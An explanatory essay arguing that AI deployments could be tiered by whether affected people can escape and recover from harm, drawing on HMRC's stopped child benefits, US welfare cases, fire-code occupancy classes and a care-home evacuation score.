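# Classifying AI deployments by whether affected people can recover, rather than by model capability

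## What risk tiers do and what they can be based on

A risk tier is a category, fixed in advance, that determines which protections an AI system must have. Regulators and AI companies use tiers so that a spam filter doesn't have to meet the same requirements as a tool for screening job applicants. For the most advanced systems, the tier usually depends on how capable the underlying model is. It could instead depend on whether the people affected can escape a harm in time and whether anyone can undo it afterwards. Fire codes similarly classify buildings by whether the people inside can get out.

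An adult might use a language model to draft emails, reading each draft before deciding whether to send it, while a 14-year-old might talk to the same model every evening as a companion. Any test of the model's abilities will give the same result for both uses. Whether they belong in the same tier depends on what the tier is for and what it measures.

### What a tier is for

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, define tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which protections and responses apply at each level. Most of the value comes from making these decisions early, before the pressure to launch builds. A company that waits until a model is finished to decide how much danger is too much will be facing a launch date and competitors, and will be tempted to find the danger tolerable. Tiers also let outsiders see how much risk a company or a government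 has agreed to accept on their behalf.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to four levels of risk, as Chee (2026) describes in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* Spam filters and AI-enabled video games count as minimal risk and face no specific requirements. Chatbots count as limited risk, and companies must tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Tools that sort résumés count as high risk, and from late 2027 high-risk systems must keep activity logs and meet high standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The EU bans systems at the top level.

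A regulator can attach protections to a tier by requiring specific measures regardless of cost, or by capping risk and letting each company choose how to keep its system under the cap. Caputo and colleagues think requiring specific measures may suit a period when the science of safeguards is immature, while a cap leaves companies room to find cheaper safeguards. Under either approach, the people affected go without protection if a system is placed in too low a tier, and they pay for safeguards they do not need or lose a useful service if the tier is too high.

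### Four things a tier can measure

Risk tiers for frontier models are usually based on capability. EU law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Company safety frameworks set comparable triggers using tests of dangerous abilities. The practical reason, according to *Risk Tiers*, is that such tests are fairly simple to run and avoid arguments about probabilities. But a test puts only a lower bound on what a model can do, and it doesn't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly criticizes these thresholds for using capability as a stand-in for risk without stating how likely or how severe the harm is.

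The second basis, expected harm, addresses that criticism by combining likelihood with severity. In an example from *Risk Tiers*, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but might not be if the chances rose to 95% and 5%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for deliberate misuse should start from expected harm, with explicit modelling of how the harm would occur and the conditions under which a developer releases the model. These quantities can be hard to estimate. Nobody has a good estimate of how severe losing control of an AI system would be, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all. In such cases, Caputo and colleagues would use representative scenarios, and would rely on capability only where scenarios fail too.

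A tier can also be based on the type of use, as in the EU's four levels, which place résumé-sorting above video games. The classification then depends on how finely lawmakers divide the uses. In Chee's summary of the EU rules, chatbots are a single class with a single duty of openness. China has separate safeguards for AI companions, including compulsory breaks, age checks and time limits for minors, and it bans intimate virtual relationships for minors. The 14-year-old's companion would therefore fall under special safeguards in China, but would be treated like any other chatbot under the EU rules as Chee summarizes them.

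The last basis for tiers is whether affected people can recover. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies classify each use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and the reversibility of error. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing language models for unfair bias, sorts fields such as medicine and hiring into bands of harm. Two of its three criteria concern recovery: whether anyone can easily correct the harm, and whether the application mainly affects at-risk groups. EU and Canadian rules also include reversibility among their criteria.

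Recovery overlaps with expected harm, since a harm that someone can undo is less severe for that reason. But an expected-harm tier requires a probability, while a recovery rating depends only on what position people would be in if the deployment went wrong. The rating can therefore be used where nobody can estimate the odds. On its own, however, it does not distinguish a one-in-ten harm from a one-in-a-million harm.

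### The basic terms, in one stopped payment

In August 2025, after a pilot the year before, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began using airline travel records on a large scale to find child benefit claimants who had moved abroad and no longer qualified. It suspended payments before asking for evidence. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC stopped 23,794 claims in this first full rollout and later confirmed that 59% of them, roughly 14,000, were eligible. Some people had booked a flight and then cancelled the trip. Others had flown out and come home by ferry or across the Irish land border, so the flight data did not show their return.

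Sources disagree about whether this was an AI failure. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the system AI-driven. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making and that its staff made each decision to suspend. HMRC's account is better evidence of how its staff worked, so the case is best read as ordinary administration. It still illustrates the terms well, because a parent without the money is in the same position whether a person or an AI system stopped it.

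A *deployment* is a model put to a particular use, for particular people, with particular powers to act. In 2025, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it found a match. When it restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped any money. If a model had done the matching both times, these would be two different deployments, because the model would have had different powers over the same families.

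An *affected person* is anyone who bears the harm, whether or not they use the system. HMRC's matching process affected parents, although none of them used it. It also affected their children, who don't claim the benefit but whose food and clothes it helps to buy.

*Reversibility* means how fully and quickly someone can undo a harm, and how much money and effort that takes. HMRC did well on the first measure. It told MPs that it had reinstated the awards of people it found still eligible and backdated their payments to the full entitlement. Its speed is harder to judge because, although it had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, it could not give the National Audit Office an average time for restarting a payment. Some of the effort fell on the parents, and those who had travelled to other European countries received a 14-page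 letter with more than 70 questions.

Undoing a harm can mean *restoration*, which returns someone to the state they were in before, or *compensation*, which gives them something of value for a harm that remains. The backdated payments restored the missing money. HMRC also offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, about £63 each. A parent who borrowed at high interest to get through October needs both, because the arrears replace the benefit but don't cover the interest.

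Full restoration is a demanding standard. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it in the context of AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. There must be a complete record of the earlier state. The party responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. HMRC met the first two conditions because it had the claim records and the power to restart payments. The third fails as soon as a landlord reacts to a missed rent payment. The second condition also concerns only the party that acted, so it can be met even when the person harmed has no power to reverse the harm, as with the parent, who could only ask HMRC to reinstate the claim.

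*Exit capacity* is a person's ability, with the help actually available, to notice a harm and leave or stop it in time. It depends on how long the person has before the harm becomes permanent and how long they need to escape or reverse it. In 2025 HMRC wrote to parents only after the suspension had begun, so even the best-organised parent could not prevent it. The month's notice made prevention possible for parents who open their post, understand the letter and can find the evidence. Help can also increase exit capacity. Once HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, a parent who could not get through the 70 questions could at least shorten the harm.

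A *recovery-based tier* is a risk tier set by reversibility and exit capacity together.

### Getting out in time and being restored afterwards

Those two ingredients should be kept separate rather than merged into a single score for "recoverability". One is whether the person can get out before the harm is complete, and the other is whether someone can restore them afterwards. American courts had to separate the two in the 1970s, also in cases about stopped benefits.

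In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how officials cut off their welfare. Recipients got seven days' notice and could object in writing. If a senior official rejected the objection, the aid stopped at once, and only then could the recipient get a hearing in person. Anyone who won that hearing received all the money wrongly withheld. The Court ruled that full repayment was not enough and that the hearing had to come first, because stopping the aid could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that a person who has to spend each day finding food is in a poor position to fight a welfare office, so the harm itself makes it harder for the victim to reverse the decision.

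Six years later, the Court reached the opposite result for disability insurance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces. It held that no full hearing was necessary before benefits stopped. Full back pay was again available, and the wait for a final decision was longer than a year. But eligibility for disability insurance did not depend on being poor. The Court reasoned that a disabled worker might have savings, a pension or a relative's earnings to live on, or could turn to welfare. It also expected written medical evidence to make mistakes less likely. Since back pay was available in both cases, it cannot explain the different results. Much of the difference lay in what the Court expected to happen to people during the wait.

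The adult with the email drafts, by contrast, has an easy exit because nothing happens until they press send, but after that there may be no restoration. Waghmare and Sufi put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their least reversible class, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because deleting it does not make the reader forget.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) expresses part of this formally. For a single AI agent, expected harm is EH = PHA × SGH × BR, where PHA is the probability that the agent takes a harmful action, SGH is the severity if it does, and BR is the "blast radius", or how widely the harm spreads. The model splits harm into reversible and irreversible parts. The operator can reduce harm in three ways: review, which catches harmful actions; reversibility, which undoes harm that has occurred;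 and prevention, which removes the opportunity for harm. The paper's central result is that review and reversibility cannot substitute for prevention against irreversible harm, because neither reduces the irreversible part. In the benefit case, no improvement in how HMRC pays arrears would undo an eviction that happened before they were paid.

### A strong form and a weak form

The proposal to sort deployments by recovery comes in two forms, and the sections that follow test both.

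The strong form assigns tiers by whether affected people can recover instead of by model capability. Two deployments with the same reversibility and the same exit capacity go into the same tier, whatever models they run on. Email drafting on the most powerful model available could be in a lower tier than companionship from a much weaker one. This form fails if some serious harms depend on what a model can do and no rating of the deployment and the people around it would capture them.

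In the weak form, recovery is a second criterion alongside capability. Xavier's framework takes this form, with one part that monitors what models can do and another that classifies each use. Waghmare and Sufi similarly write that reversibility "complements capability restrictions", and they decline to substitute it for judging severity. The weak form is easier to defend, but its defenders still have to show that recovery adds something that type of use and expected harm don't already capture.

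Schemes with several axes also need a rule for combining them, and that rule determines how much recovery can affect a deployment's tier. Toh and Jain, whose scheme governs who may have access to a model, rate each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of its field, and its usage and safety record. They then assign the system the highest tier that any of the four indicates. A frontier model offered for schoolwork therefore stays in a high tier, "because purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". If recovery were added to such a scheme as a fifth axis, it could raise a deployment's tier but never lower it.

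## How fire codes came to classify buildings by who can get out

The Life Safety Code is the main American set of rules for getting people out of burning buildings. It is published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit, and is binding only where a government adopts it. According to an NFPA fact sheet apparently written in 2009, 43 states had adopted it statewide. The code classifies every building by who is inside and what they do there, and this occupancy classification largely determines which exits, alarms and sprinklers the building must have. The NFPA developed this system over decades, and most of the steps followed a fire that killed many people.

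### Matching exits to people

In March 1911 a fire in the Triangle shirtwaist factory, on the top floors of the Asch Building in New York, killed 146 people. A locked door blocked one of the stairways, and the outside fire escape collapsed. The next month the NFPA's quarterly journal called the common iron fire escape "a pitiful delusion", because flames from the windows of one floor could trap everyone above it.

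The NFPA created a Committee on Safety to Life in June 1913. *Fire Protection History-Part 90* (Schulte, 2012) reprints the committee's first report, from 1914, which lists the Asch Building among seven disasters that together killed more than 1,000 people. Some of the buildings were timber and others supposedly fireproof, but the committee judged the exits inadequate in all of them. It also found that most state and city laws on exits were badly deficient.

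New York's labor law of 1913 was an exception. It allowed 14 people on each upper floor of a new building for every 22 inches of stair width, the committee's figure for the width of an average man. The lawmakers reasoned that 14 people could stand in single file on the stairs between two floors, so everyone in the building could take shelter in the stairwell even if the line stopped moving. Sprinklers raised the allowance by half. Owners of existing buildings with too few stairs had to limit the number of workers.

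By 1917 the committee was comparing how long people had to leave a building with how long they would need. In the report reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 71* (2012), it set the longest acceptable time for emptying a building at about three minutes if the building was highly inflammable, four if moderately so and five if only slightly. The time needed depended on the number of people and the width of the stairs, and the committee assumed that 45 people a minute could pass down each unit of stair width.

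The committee stopped varying the time limit for schools. Its 1922 school code, in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 180* (2013), required every school to be able to empty in three minutes and to have the same exits whether or not its construction resisted fire. In the committee's example, a school has 225 pupils on each of two upper floors. In three minutes, 135 pupils can pass down one unit of stair width, so 450 pupils need 3.3 units, or two stairways that are each two units wide. The school must also add a third stairway, because the committee assumed that smoke or fire would block the largest one.

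The same report outlined a complete code arranged by type of occupancy, from factories to docks. Hospitals, asylums and prisons, which all house people who cannot simply walk out, shared one class. Committee member Frances Perkins had witnessed the Triangle fire and later became US Secretary of Labor. In 1927 the NFPA published the combined rules as the Building Exits Code.

### What later fires changed

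On November 28, 1942, a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people. Inspectors had judged the exits sufficient eight days earlier. Duval (2006), in *NFPA Case Study*, puts the crowd at more than 1,000, in rooms with a reported capacity of about 600. The revolving door at the main entrance jammed, and firefighters found about 200 bodies there and about 100 more at an inward-opening door that the crowd had pushed shut. Several other doors were locked or hidden. The fire crossed the club in at most five minutes, according to the Boston Fire Department's report, quoted in JLC's *The Cocoanut Grove Fire*.

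Part of the problem was that many jurisdictions did not classify restaurants and nightclubs as places of public assembly, which had stricter exit rules. The NFPA's 1942 code already grouped nightclubs with theatres. After the fire, officials widened the public assembly class, and many more jurisdictions adopted the NFPA's code. The 1946 edition changed how exits were measured and added rules on lighting, signs and loose chairs in nightclubs.

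In December 1946 a fire at the Winecoff Hotel in Atlanta killed 119 people. The hotel had a single stairway, open to the corridors, so smoke and flames cut off the only way down. *Fire Protection History-Part 269* (Schulte, 2014) shows that the committee had called for two exits remote from each other as early as 1918. But its rules had no legal force of their own, and it had written them for builders, in language that didn't work well as law. The NFPA began rewording the code so that governments could enact it, and revisions appeared from 1948. No single fire prompted the full rewrite of 1966, which completed this work by putting the code into legal language under a new title, the Code for Safety to Life from Fire in Buildings and Structures.

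The Beverly Hills Supper Club fire in Kentucky, which killed 164 people in 1977, showed how much escape depends on noticing the danger. The club had no fire alarm. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Assembly occupancy fires that wrote NFPA 101* estimates that 20 minutes passed before an employee warned the audience of more than 1,000 in the largest room. Smoke and flames soon blocked two of the room's three exits. The next edition of the code required alarms with voice messages in places of assembly for more than 300 people.

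On February 20, 2003, stage fireworks ignited foam on the walls of the Station nightclub in Rhode Island. Most of the more than 440 people inside headed for the front door, the corridor to it jammed, and 100 people died. The Life Safety Code already restricted such foam, but nobody had enforced the restriction there. Emergency amendments that took effect that August required sprinklers in all new nightclubs and in existing ones for more than 100 people. They also required a trained crowd manager and an inspection of the exits before each opening.

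The 2006 edition then raised the required capacity of a new nightclub's main entrance from half of the occupants to two-thirds. The other exits must still have room for half, which brings the total to 117% of the occupants. The spare capacity makes sense because people in a hurry tend to leave the way they came in, even when there are other exits.

A Rhode Island commission recommended treating a restaurant's operation as a nightclub, with a dense crowd and dim lights, as a change of use. The building would be the same, but it would need new protections. A language model's use changes in much the same way when it goes from drafting emails to keeping a teenager company.

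### How the present code sorts a building

Under the present code, a local or federal authority assigns each building to an occupancy class. General chapters on matters such as exits and alarms apply to every building, and the chapter for its class adjusts those requirements. Each class usually has one chapter for new buildings and another for existing ones.

An office is a business occupancy, where people are mostly awake, able to walk and spread thinly. The 1922 committee tentatively allowed 100 square feet of floor per office worker, compared with 40 per pupil in a school. Schools have their own occupancy class. The children can walk, but there are many of them and they depend on adults to direct them, so alarms and drills are especially important.

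A nursing home is a health care occupancy because most of its residents are *incapable of self-preservation*, meaning they cannot respond to an emergency without help. This depends on what a person can do in a fire, so a diagnosis or a piece of equipment is not enough to determine it. The Joint Commission's *Life Safety Code Requirements for Behavioral Health Care* notes that using a wheelchair does not by itself make someone incapable of self-preservation.

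A prisoner may be fitter than an office worker but cannot open the door to escape a fire. An older model building code, quoted by the State of Nevada, put care homes and prisons in the same institutional class. The Life Safety Code now has separate chapters for prisons, though its definition of health care still covers patients confined by security measures outside their control.

An operator that locks people in has extra duties. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which makes the Life Safety Code a condition of payment for many health facilities, explains the rules for locked wards in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Fire Safety Requirements for Certain Health Care Facilities* (2016). All staff must have keys. The ward needs smoke detectors and full sprinkler coverage, and the locks must release if the power fails, the detectors sense smoke or water flows through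 the sprinklers.

### The four-patient rule

Outpatients' ability to escape can change during the day, so the code classifies clinics by how many patients cannot get out on their own at any one time. Gregory Harrington, an NFPA engineer, explains the rule in ANSI's *When it Comes to Health Care Facilities, It Is Important to Classify*. A doctor's or dentist's office is normally a business occupancy, like an insurance office, because patients can leave on their own. If it treats four or more patients at once who are incapable of self-preservation, it becomes an ambulatory health care occupancy and must meet stricter requirements.

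A dental practice with two patients under anaesthesia and two more recovering from it moves up from the business class, because for an hour none of the four could escape a fire alone. This applies even though they all walked in and will walk out that afternoon. A dialysis clinic can move up without sedating anyone, since its patients need help to disconnect from the machines. A facility with four or more such patients staying as inpatients moves up again, to the full health care class.

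The rule counts patients who are incapable of self-preservation at the same time, so a dentist who sedates 12 people a day, one after another, stays in the business class. To apply the rule, somebody has to know the peak number. Colorado Springs requires outpatient care facilities to keep a fire plan that states the maximum number of these patients and where in the building they will be.

The threshold is best understood as a rough guess about when help will run short, because a fourth sedated patient is no more helpless than the third but adds to the number of people the staff must move at once. Other rule-makers treat such clinics differently. The International Code Council (ICC), which publishes a widely used model building code, leaves them in the business group but requires sprinklers once four patients cannot get out on their own. Its count includes patients who arrived in that condition,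 if the staff have accepted responsibility for them. As of July 2026, the federal rule in eCFR's *Condition for coverage* requires surgical centres that take Medicare patients to meet the ambulatory standard "regardless of the number of patients served".

### Protecting people where they are

A hospital cannot be evacuated in three minutes. Some patients are unconscious or on life support, and moving them down a stairway could injure or kill them even if the fire never reached their floor. ICC's *Care Facilities Spectrum*, an undated table, bases the fire response on how many residents are capable of self-preservation. The response is evacuation in a group home where everyone is capable, evacuation in stages where some residents are not, and "defend in place" in nursing homes and hospitals, where many are not.

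Under this approach, walls and doors that resist smoke divide each floor into compartments. Staff close the doors and, if necessary, wheel the patients nearest the fire into the next compartment on the same floor, while sprinklers hold the fire back. The 1914 committee had already ranked such horizontal exits above every kind of stair, and it endorsed a standard that required the area on each side of the wall to hold the people from both sides. The approach makes up for poor exit capacity by giving people more time. For some residential care homes, the code also scores how well the residents could evacuate.

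A patient who cannot get out depends entirely on equipment and staff, so small defects become serious. CMS bans roller latches, which hold doors closed, from hospital and nursing home corridors because fire investigators found that many had failed to protect residents in their rooms. In 2003, fires at nursing homes in Hartford and Nashville killed 31 residents. A government audit the next year called sprinklers the most effective single protection for such homes, and CMS later required every nursing home to have them by August 2013. If a hospital's sprinklers are out of service for more than ten hours in a day, the hospital must evacuate the affected building or post a fire watch.

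### The hazard still counts

Besides considering the occupants, the code still classifies a building's contents as low, ordinary or high hazard. Fire cannot spread through low-hazard contents on their own. Ordinary contents burn moderately fast or give off considerable smoke, and high-hazard contents burn extremely fast or may explode. Building codes also have a separate high-hazard class for buildings that hold large quantities of dangerous materials, such as explosives.

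Fire codes use the two kinds of classification together. The code grades wall and ceiling materials by how quickly flames spread across them. According to Duval, a general assembly area in an existing building may use any of the three permitted grades if it holds 300 people or fewer, but only the better two if it holds more. According to code text reproduced by ASHE, patients leaving an outpatient centre may escape through a neighbouring occupancy with weaker exit rules, unless it has high-hazard contents. Fire codes are therefore a precedent for the weak form of the proposal, in which recovery counts alongside what the system can do, but give little support to the strong form.

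### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A fire is easy to recognise, happens in one place and is usually over within hours. Inspectors can measure a stairway before anyone needs it. The rules are still less exact than they look. Robert Moulton, the committee's secretary, told the NFPA's 1929 meeting that real knowledge would require burning two crowded buildings, one with 38-inch stairways and one with 42-inch, and counting the survivors. Nobody could do that, so the committee relied on its judgment and on past fires, as Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 111* (2013) records.

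Many AI harms are harder to notice than a fire, and escape from them is harder to measure. An applicant wrongly rejected by a résumé-sorting tool may see only an ordinary rejection, with no sign that she should appeal. A teenager may come to depend on a companion chatbot over several months, with no particular evening when an alarm should sound. Neither case has an agreed measure equivalent to an exit's 45 people a minute. A rating of exit capacity would have to start with whether the people affected could notice the harm at all, a problem that fire codes can largely solve by requiring an alarm bell.

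Fire codes also cover only half of what a recovery-based tier would measure. They address whether people can get out, but contain little about restoring what people lose. The 1922 school code reads, "Property damage from fire is not the concern of this code". That is reasonable when the harm to prevent is death. A wrongly stopped benefit or a rejected job application may be partly or wholly reversible, and fire codes provide no way to rate how reversible the harm is.

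The history is also a poor model for timing. Duval observes that codes had covered many of the causes of these fires for generations, but governments still had to adopt and enforce them. The pressure to do so often came from mass deaths in a single night. A harm that falls on thousands of people separately may never create that pressure. The Committee on Safety to Life had noticed a version of this problem by 1914, when it wrote that most of the total toll came from numerous fires that each killed or injured only a few people. The NFPA's report forms had never included a question about casualties, so the committee asked members to report every death and injury, even if they reported nothing else about the fire.

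## How care homes were scored on whether residents could escape

An occupancy class works well when the people in a building are roughly alike. American care homes in the late 1970s housed a mix of people, so fire researchers at the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, tried to measure how hard it would be to get each home's residents out. *A Fire Safety Evaluation System for Board and Care Homes* (Nelson, Levin and colleagues, 1983) describes the method and its tests. The score in effect rates exit capacity, because it covers both the residents and the help they would actually have.

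### Residents who fitted neither class

Board and care homes gave people with disabilities lodging, meals and some personal help, but no nursing. Their number was growing as states moved people out of large institutions, and by one estimate there were 300,000 homes with about two million residents. The Life Safety Code had no chapter for them, so officials used either the nursing-home chapters, written for buildings where most residents could not save themselves, or the lodging-house chapter, written for buildings where everyone could.

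Many residents were somewhere between able and unable to escape on their own. A person might walk out unaided in a daytime drill but sleep through an alarm after taking a sedative. Under a 1977 federal rule, a small home for people with developmental disabilities could use the lodging-house requirements only if a doctor or psychologist certified that every resident could walk, follow directions and act to save themselves. If even one resident could not, the whole home had to meet the nursing-home requirements, which were expensive and ruled out ordinary household stairs, even though these places were supposed to feel like homes. Some inspectors enforced the rules loosely because they didn't want to close a well-run home.

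Federal officials asked the bureau for something better in 1977, and widened the request in 1980 after a series of fatal fires in homes for elderly and mentally ill people. The researchers visited more than 60 homes and looked for an existing test they could use. IQ tests covered vocabulary and abstract thought, which have little to do with escaping a fire. Nine scales of everyday behaviour were more relevant, but none measured whether a person could evacuate.

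### Time available and time needed

Like the NFPA's committee in 1917, Nelson and colleagues compared the time people have to leave a building with the time they need. Walls that don't burn and doors that hold back smoke increase the time available, and smoke detectors let people use more of it. The residents' disabilities and the number of staff determine the time needed. A home is safe enough if the longest evacuation anyone should expect is shorter than the least time residents are likely to have.

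An improvement on one side can therefore make up for a shortfall on the other, up to a point. The owner of an unsafe home could improve the building, hire another night worker or accept fewer residents with severe disabilities.

The draft rules sorted homes into four levels by how long it took all residents and staff to reach safety after the alarm. The limit was about three minutes for a *prompt* home, the same as in the 1922 school code, about eight minutes for a *moderate* home and about 13 minutes for a *slow* home. If a home needed longer, evacuation was rated *impractical*. A prompt home had to meet roughly the requirements for a lodging house or hotel, and a large home where evacuation was impractical had to meet those for a nursing home. The version the NFPA adopted had only three levels, prompt, slow and impractical, which appear in its *Appendix F Life Safety Code*.

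### Scoring each resident

The evacuation difficulty score, or E-score, compares the help residents need with the help available. It starts with a worksheet that scores each resident. A score of 20 means the resident may need one worker's full attention for the whole evacuation, and 40 means the resident may need two workers throughout.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Risk of resisting evacuation | 0 minimal, 6 mild, 20 strong |
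| Mobility | 0 starts and finishes alone, 3 slow, 6 needs limited help, 20 needs full help or is very slow |
| Loss of consciousness | 0 no significant risk, 6 partial, 20 total |
| Need for a second helper | 0 none, 30 for part of the evacuation, 40 for most of it |
| Response to instructions | 1 follows them, 3 needs supervision, 10 needs close attention or may not respond |
| Waking to the alarm | 0 probable, 6 not probable |
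| Performance in fire drills | 8 for not leaving promptly, 4 for not finding another way out, 6 for not staying at the meeting point, added together |

A resident's overall score is the highest of the seven scores. Adding them would count the same help twice, since a worker carrying someone out does no extra work if that person also can't plan a second route. The researchers accepted that some combinations of disabilities might be worse than either disability alone, but thought accounting for them wasn't worth complicating the form. Every resident scores at least 1 because a bigger group is harder to supervise, even if everyone in it can walk out alone.

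Raters had to base scores on behaviour that staff had already seen, using the resident's performance on a typical bad day, because people often perform below their ability in the stress of a real fire. Rare failures did not count. A resident got points for seizures only after six episodes in three months, or if stress was likely to bring one on. A resident's refusal to leave a bedroom to visit their parents was not evidence that they would refuse to leave during a fire. If a resident obeyed some workers better than others, raters used the rating for the worker the resident was least likely to obey.

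In an early worksheet, the researchers asked raters directly about "behavior under stress". Raters disagreed about this more than about anything else, so the researchers replaced the question with the bad-day rule.

The point values came from expert judgement. The researchers sent out a form that described pairs of people, and respondents chose which person in each pair should get the place in a better-protected home. The researchers received 20 completed forms and used the answers to draft the values, which a panel of specialists then revised. The panel also endorsed the ratio of 20 to 1 between a resident who needs full physical help and one who needs none.

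### One house, before and after a night worker

The calculation for the whole home is:

E-score = (total of resident scores × floor factor) ÷ total of staff scores

In a small home, the floor factor is 0.8 if every bedroom is on a floor with a direct exit, 1.0 if any bedroom is one floor away from an exit, and 1.2 if any is two or more floors away. A worker who is awake and on duty scores 20, and one who is asleep scores 16 if the alarm is loud enough. The calculation uses the hours when evacuation would be hardest, usually late at night. In the draft, a score of up to 1.5 counted as prompt, up to 3.0 as moderate, up to 5.0 as slow, and anything higher as impractical.

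In a hypothetical two-storey house, six residents sleep upstairs. The first leaves reliably in every drill and scores 1. The second takes two minutes to get ready and reach the exit, and scores 3. The third has never shown that he can find another way out if the usual one is blocked, and scores 4. The fourth needs help getting out of bed and scores 6. The fifth waits for someone to fetch her (8) and hasn't learned a second route (4), so she scores 12. The sixth cannot leave unless a worker carries him, and scores 20. The total for the house is 46.

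At night one worker sleeps in the house, so the E-score is 46 × 1.0 ÷ 16, or about 2.9, which barely makes the home moderate. If the owner adds a second worker who stays awake near the residents, the staff total rises to 36 and the score falls to about 1.3, which makes the home prompt.

The requirements for the building are now lower, although the residents are no more capable. Under the draft rules, a small home rated moderate needed two separate escape routes and wall finishes that spread flame fairly slowly. A home rated prompt could have one protected route with an alternative means of escape, and its finishes could be more flammable. The owner could therefore pay someone to work nights instead of building a second staircase.

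The alarm can matter even more than the extra worker. If it produces less than 70 decibels at the sleeping worker's pillow, that worker scores 2 points, and the original E-score of 2.9 becomes 23. The limit comes from an experiment in which sleeping adults woke to an alarm that loud in about ten seconds. A sleeping worker is nearly as useful as one who is awake if the alarm is loud enough to wake them, but otherwise may not find out about the fire in time.

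A score can be read very roughly as the number of immobile people staff might have to bring out one after another. The cut-offs were reached more by negotiation. Nelson and colleagues mailed descriptions of 18 example homes to a group of experts and asked how much fire protection each home needed. Thirteen replied, and each disagreed with the majority about at least one home. The researchers used the answers to set cut-offs of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6, plus one at 3.6 because there were then five levels. A new panel reviewed real floor plans and test cases, decided that the resident ratings were already cautious enough, and relaxed the cut-offs to the final 1.5, 3.0 and 5.0.

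The numbers look more exact than they are. The definitions give times in minutes, but nobody had confirmed by measurement that a home scoring 3.0 takes eight minutes to empty. The researchers asked for better estimates of the time available to escape and the time needed, and reported that they knew of no current funding for research on how long disabled residents take to evacuate.

### Where the trading stopped

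A low E-score was not always enough. To use the score, a home needed a written plan, staff trained to carry it out and at least six fire drills a year. Each worker it counted had to stay in the house and be able to help every resident. The home also needed enough staff on duty for the resident who needed the most help. If one resident needed two helpers, a single night worker was not enough, even if the average burden on staff was low. The only exception was for a building at the strictest level of protection, where the resident could shelter in a bedroom and the worker could close the door.

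A home with more than 30 residents had to meet at least the requirements for a slow home, no matter how good its score was.

The researchers scored the building with the same caution. They gave points for features such as sprinklers, alarms and escape routes, but a building had to pass in three separate subsystems as well as overall. *Fire control* covers keeping the fire small and contained, *egress* covers getting people out, and *refuge* covers protecting people who stay inside. If only the total counts, as in an ordinary points system, a building can lack something essential and still pass because it does well elsewhere.

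The worksheet for small homes shows the difference. A prompt home needed at least 0 points for fire control, 3 for egress, 1 for refuge and 0 overall. Suppose a house has sprinklers and a manual alarm but no smoke detectors, and otherwise just meets the minimum requirements. Overall, the sprinklers add 8 points and the alarm adds 1, while the missing detectors subtract 4 and the flammable wall finishes subtract 3. The total is 2, which passes. For egress, the sprinklers count for half, so they add only 4 points, while the alarm adds 1 and the missing detectors still subtract 4. The house scores 1 where it needs 3, so it fails. Residents may learn about a fire too late, even if the sprinklers can control it.

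### What the tests found

In December 1978, while the worksheet was still a draft, a fire struck a state school in Ellisville, Mississippi. Staff helped the researchers rate all 63 residents of the two wards involved. Of the 42 who died or were injured, 26 had no awareness of fire and needed full guidance. Only 4 of the 21 who escaped unhurt were in that category. Twenty of those 21 could follow spoken instructions, compared with 30 of the 42 casualties.

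Surprisingly, the casualties did not differ in mobility from the people who escaped unhurt. Staff had prioritized rescuing residents in wheelchairs, and Nelson and colleagues thought this might have offset those residents' greater risk. The people in more danger may have been those who could walk but didn't understand that they had to leave. The raters knew who had died when they filled in the forms, so hindsight may have influenced some ratings.

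The researchers also tested whether different raters gave the same resident the same scores. In homes run by six organisations in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, average agreement was 0.60 on kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa normally subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but the researchers describe theirs as uncorrected for chance, so the figure is hard to interpret and may be less impressive than it looks. They later improved the instructions and dropped the least reliable factor, but did not retest the final version.

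The main field test covered 151 homes across eight states in the summer of 1981. The homes were not a representative sample, because the researchers had asked for variety and for plenty of severely disabled residents. Teams observed 99 fire drills, of which 82 had data good enough to compare the E-score with the time the last resident took to reach safety. Homes with higher scores tended to take longer, though the researchers found eight clear mismatches.

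Three of these homes emptied quickly despite very high scores. They had no alarm that could reliably alert staff, but this made little difference in a daytime drill when everyone was awake. The other five had low scores but emptied slowly, mostly because they had many residents or had rarely held a drill. The researchers argued that other rules, such as the minimum level for large homes and the requirement for six drills a year, would have caught these cases. That is a fair defence of the rules as a whole, but it also means that the score alone would have misled an inspector.

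The drills took place under easy conditions, with residents awake, staff expecting a drill and no smoke. Only 10 of the 82 drills took more than two minutes. The field test therefore provides little evidence about evacuation during a real fire at night, which the score is meant to describe.

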